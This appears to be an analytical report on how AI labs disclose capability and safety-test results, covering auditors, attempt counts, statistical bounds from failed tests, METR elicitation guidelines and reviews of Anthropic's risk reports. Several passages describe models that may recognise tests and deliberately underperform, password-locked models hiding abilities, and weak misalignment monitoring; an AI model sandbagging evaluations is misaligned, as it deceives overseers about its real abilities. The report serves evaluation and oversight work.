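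Outside auditors may offer the best opportunity to check capability claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether the companies' safety controls work. Those controls include monitoring what models can do, so the auditors will probably see some of the records needed to check a capability claim. Their task doesn't include checking what the companies tell the public about their models' achievements.

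The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies choose the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors chosen this way be required to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They think the levels of auditing that could rule out serious deception are not yet feasible. Checking a sample of runs against a log is a much smaller job, and the companies could add it to the auditors' instructions when they hire them.

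## What disclosure would add to forecasting and risk assessment

If labs disclosed the number of attempts, the budget and the date of each result, forecasters could estimate how much of a success came from a better model and how soon others will be able to repeat it. Risk assessors could also judge a lab's claim that its model can't do something dangerous. Missing information tends to exaggerate breakthroughs, but in this kind of claim it tends to make a model look weaker than it is.

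### Telling a better model from a bigger budget

When a new model solves more problems than an old one, the model may be better, or the lab may have spent more on each problem. Results for both models at several budgets help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI's SRE-Bench scores for Astra and the older Sol are figures of this kind:

| Model | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
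| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Three more attempts raised Sol's score by 12.8 points, which is 40% of the 32.1-point gap between the models' single-attempt scores. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, Sol's four attempts cost about twice as much as Astra's one and still solved fewer tasks. That would suggest that most of the gain came from the model. But OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, so Astra may have reasoned for much longer in its single attempt. A token count beside each score would show whether it did.

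The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's mathematics releases. The newer model's success rate in October was 9%. If OpenAI tried 12 problems to get its ten results in August, the rate fell from 83%, but if it tried 400, the rate rose from 2.5%. A forecaster can't tell which happened without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried in August, and would also need to know whether the October problems were easier.

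A lab should report the computing used to run ordinary programs separately from the model's tokens, because the kind of computing matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, which launched its benchmark of unsolved problems, listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. In one such case, a model suggests a search program and a company runs it on a supercomputer for a month. The solution would be valid but would show less mathematical insight than one the model had reasoned out.

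### How soon other people will have the same ability

A first success shows what a lab can do with an unreleased model and a large budget. Forecasters can estimate when an ordinary customer could do the same by comparing the date and cost of that success with those of the first success on a public model.

Labs rarely publish the dates of their internal progress. An exception came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released data on three models that the company had kept to itself. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

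| Model | Score | Public by 4 December? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, August | 175.8 | No |
| Opus 5.5, September | 177.4 | Yes |
| Internal model, September | 181.8 | No |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude model | 179.4 | Yes |
| Internal model, November | 186.3 | No |

A public Claude model had overtaken the August internal model by September, but more than two months later no public model had matched the September internal model. In early December, anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its launches was therefore at least two months behind.

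The delay for customers may exceed these figures, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a longer or shorter delay for a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software.

Disclosing costs would help forecasters estimate how quickly an ability becomes affordable. At Astra's prices, the Navier–Stokes proof took about $6.5 million of output tokens. If, a year later, a public model could produce a comparable proof for $65,000, and costs kept falling at the same rate, the price would drop to $6,500 in another six months. If that first hundredfold drop took three years instead, the next tenfold drop would take 18 months, giving a university planning its research or a government worried about misuse three times as long to prepare.

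The second measurement is hard to make because later models can learn a proof once a lab publishes it. A cheap repetition may then show only that the model learned the answer in training. Levent Alpöge's rerun of OpenAI's ten August problems avoided this because it used Fable, which Anthropic had released before OpenAI announced its proofs. Fable solved five of the problems, so a public model could already do half of what OpenAI announced. For models trained after the announcement, testers need new problems of similar difficulty.

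Both the initial and later costs should include failed runs. If the lab got lucky on its first attempt, the cost of that attempt is too low a starting point, and the later fall in cost will look slower than it was.

### Claims that a model can't do something

When a lab reports that a model can't help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, its evidence is the model's failures in testing. A single success can refute the claim, so the lab benefits from testing too little. Omitting one successful run from a safety report can mislead readers as much as omitting hundreds of failures from a list of mathematical results.

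The number of attempts limits what a run of failures can prove. If *n* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

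| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of about 14%, and a criminal who made 20 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a rate of 1% may be dangerous. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that all 20 of the lab's tests would fail, but someone who tried 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

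Someone who uses a model to generate many attempts at an attack must still recognise which one works. A hacker can run 500 attacks and see which one gets in, but someone with 500 recipes for a biological weapon can't test them as easily. A model with a low success rate is therefore less worrying for biological weapons than for hacking.

The bound is too optimistic when attempts aren't independent. If a model always succeeds at one in ten dangerous tasks and always fails at the rest, 20 attempts at one randomly chosen task would all fail 90% of the time, but single attempts at 20 randomly chosen tasks would all fail only 12% of the time. A lab should report the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts.

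Tests with human volunteers have the same weakness. Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much access raises the success rate. If a model raised the rate from 10% to 30%, a study with 20 people in each group would usually fail to detect the difference. The study would need about 60 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting it. A finding of no significant effect may therefore mean only that the study was small.

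### Whether the testers tried hard enough

The upper bound applies only to the set-up the lab tested. Elicitation, the effort to find a model's best performance, can raise the success rate through better prompts, tools or training. If Epoch AI had stopped each attempt on its 68 Erdős conjectures at $200, Astra would have solved none, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 4.3%. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, or 7.4%.

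Under METR's published guidelines on elicitation, testers improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks, then measure it on a separate test set. They should train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best available scaffold, and use whichever version scores highest. Picking the best version is right for a safety test because an attacker would do the same, although it inflates an advertised score.

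The testers then sort the remaining failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, give up with most of its budget left, or receive only half the instructions because of a software bug. Testers must fix these and rerun the task, patch the error and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.
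- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to fix such failures on the development set, but leave any that appear on the test set.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that might cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes on other tasks. Testers can treat these as spurious, or try to fix the main ones on the development set and accept what remains.

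Suppose a lab reports 20 failures in 20 runs, and the transcripts show eight refusals, five crashes and seven real failures. Only the seven real failures are evidence about the model's ability, so the upper bound on its success rate is 35% rather than 14%. If the lab can't repair and repeat the other 13 runs, it may have to count them as successes under METR's rules, which would raise the score from zero to 65%. A reader who saw only "0 of 20" would not know that the score could change this much.

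METR counts a refusal as a success, even though the public model is supposed to refuse, because someone might steal the model and retrain it, or find a prompt that gets around the refusal. METR also wants to make it harder for a lab to tune a model to fail the particular tasks in a test.

The guidelines also list warning signs. Elicitation was probably poor if the model fails easy tasks. Testers may be gaming the result if the score falls after they exclude or repeat some runs. Testers can check their method on an older model whose abilities they know, or on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A method that doesn't uncover the hidden ability may miss others.

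At the end, the testers explain each failure and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team should ideally try to beat their score, which is a much better check than the declaration alone because it could prove the testers wrong. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks labs to describe their elicitation but doesn't require a second team.

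METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them when it wrote them. The recommendations may also fail if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Publishing the number of attempts wouldn't reveal deliberate failure, because a model could do badly on purpose in all of them.

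### Where missing information has misled outsiders

For years, outsiders had to guess how much computing went into training Claude. In December 2026 Anthropic said that public estimates had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer.

A forecaster who misjudges how much compute a lab used to train a model will also misjudge how much of the progress came from better methods. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 20 times the training compute. A forecaster who thinks the lab used 10 times as much compute will conclude that better methods contributed only a factor of two. If the lab used only twice as much, better methods contributed a factor of 10. Smaller companies may catch up sooner in the second case, because copying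 methods costs them less than buying chips.

The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement, which said only "most", was consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. A figure for each model would have shown whether they did.

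According to 机器之心, Anthropic had been calling since June for a lower threshold of 10^25, which gave it a policy reason to make the statement. That doesn't make the statement false, but outsiders learned the fact when it suited the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute between uses. This would be more useful if they did it on a fixed schedule.

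An accurate number can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of o3 on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But on Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what o3 gained from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

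Seeing confidential evidence has also changed outsiders' assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The three METR researchers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm.

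A second review concerned the risk that AI could speed up AI research beyond people's control. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That statement would have been equally true if the factor had been 1.2, but in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

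After seeing the private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews upheld the main conclusion but rejected some of the reassurance behind it. This matters most for later models, because limited ability will eventually stop being a reason for confidence.

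The public can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Speeding up other developers is a real drawback of publication if one thinks AI is advancing too quickly, and it is one of the better arguments for showing some records only to auditors.

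Academic papers have a different problem. They often test models that are behind the best available, which tends to make AI look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models. In the 12,668 papers whose models it could compare with the best public model at the time of testing, the median model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

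Many papers also left out how researchers had tested the model. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap, old model with reasoning off and no access to the web.

Small handicaps can compound. If nine separate choices, such as an older model or a missing tool, each preserve 90% of a system's performance, together they preserve only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that this calculation assumes the effects are independent, which they aren't in practice.

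The 10-point gap is uncertain because only 18% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, and the researchers had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.5 points. Authors who report dates may choose better models, or the estimated dates may be too late. The study also didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how many papers would have reached a different conclusion with a newer model.

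### Would forecasts actually improve?

Discounting every announcement to account for unreported failures would probably have made forecasters' recent predictions worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took what company leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done well.

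Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, about 28 years after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

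These results don't depend only on labs' claims about their models. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Omitting failed runs from an announcement can't raise that figure. There were exceptions. Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

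Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow mainly because of how he extended the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the previous two. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a rate halfway between the two. Dated results from internal models might have helped, but a full list of failed runs wouldn't have settled the question.

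The o3 episode shows how discounting a lab's announced results can mislead forecasters. OpenAI announced a score of 25% on FrontierMath, and the released model scored 10%. By the end of 2025 the best score was about 40%, so the inflated figure was a better guide to the following year than the lower one a sceptic would have trusted. Results that need extreme amounts of compute today often become ordinary later, so forecasters who ignore them miss an early warning.

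Selective reporting also distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure. If labs exaggerate by half every year, a true rise from 10% to 20% will look like a rise from 15% to 30%, which is still a doubling. The trend becomes misleading when reporting habits change, for example if a lab that used to publish its average score starts publishing its best one.

It seems sensible to discount an announcement heavily when estimating how reliable or cheap a system is now, and much less when estimating what AI will do next year. Disclosure would let forecasters make both estimates from the same announcement. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and with a lot. It also compares six forecasting methods by testing them against past results, but it doesn't measure how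 much forecasts improve when labs disclose more.

An experiment could measure how much disclosure improves forecasts. Researchers would give one group of forecasters only the labs' announcements, and give another group the same announcements with the numbers of attempts, costs and failures. Both groups would predict how each model would do on new problems with a fixed budget. An independent tester would then run the models, and the researchers would compare the groups' errors. The results would arrive within weeks, and items that didn't improve the predictions could come off the disclosure form, unless auditors needed them for something else.
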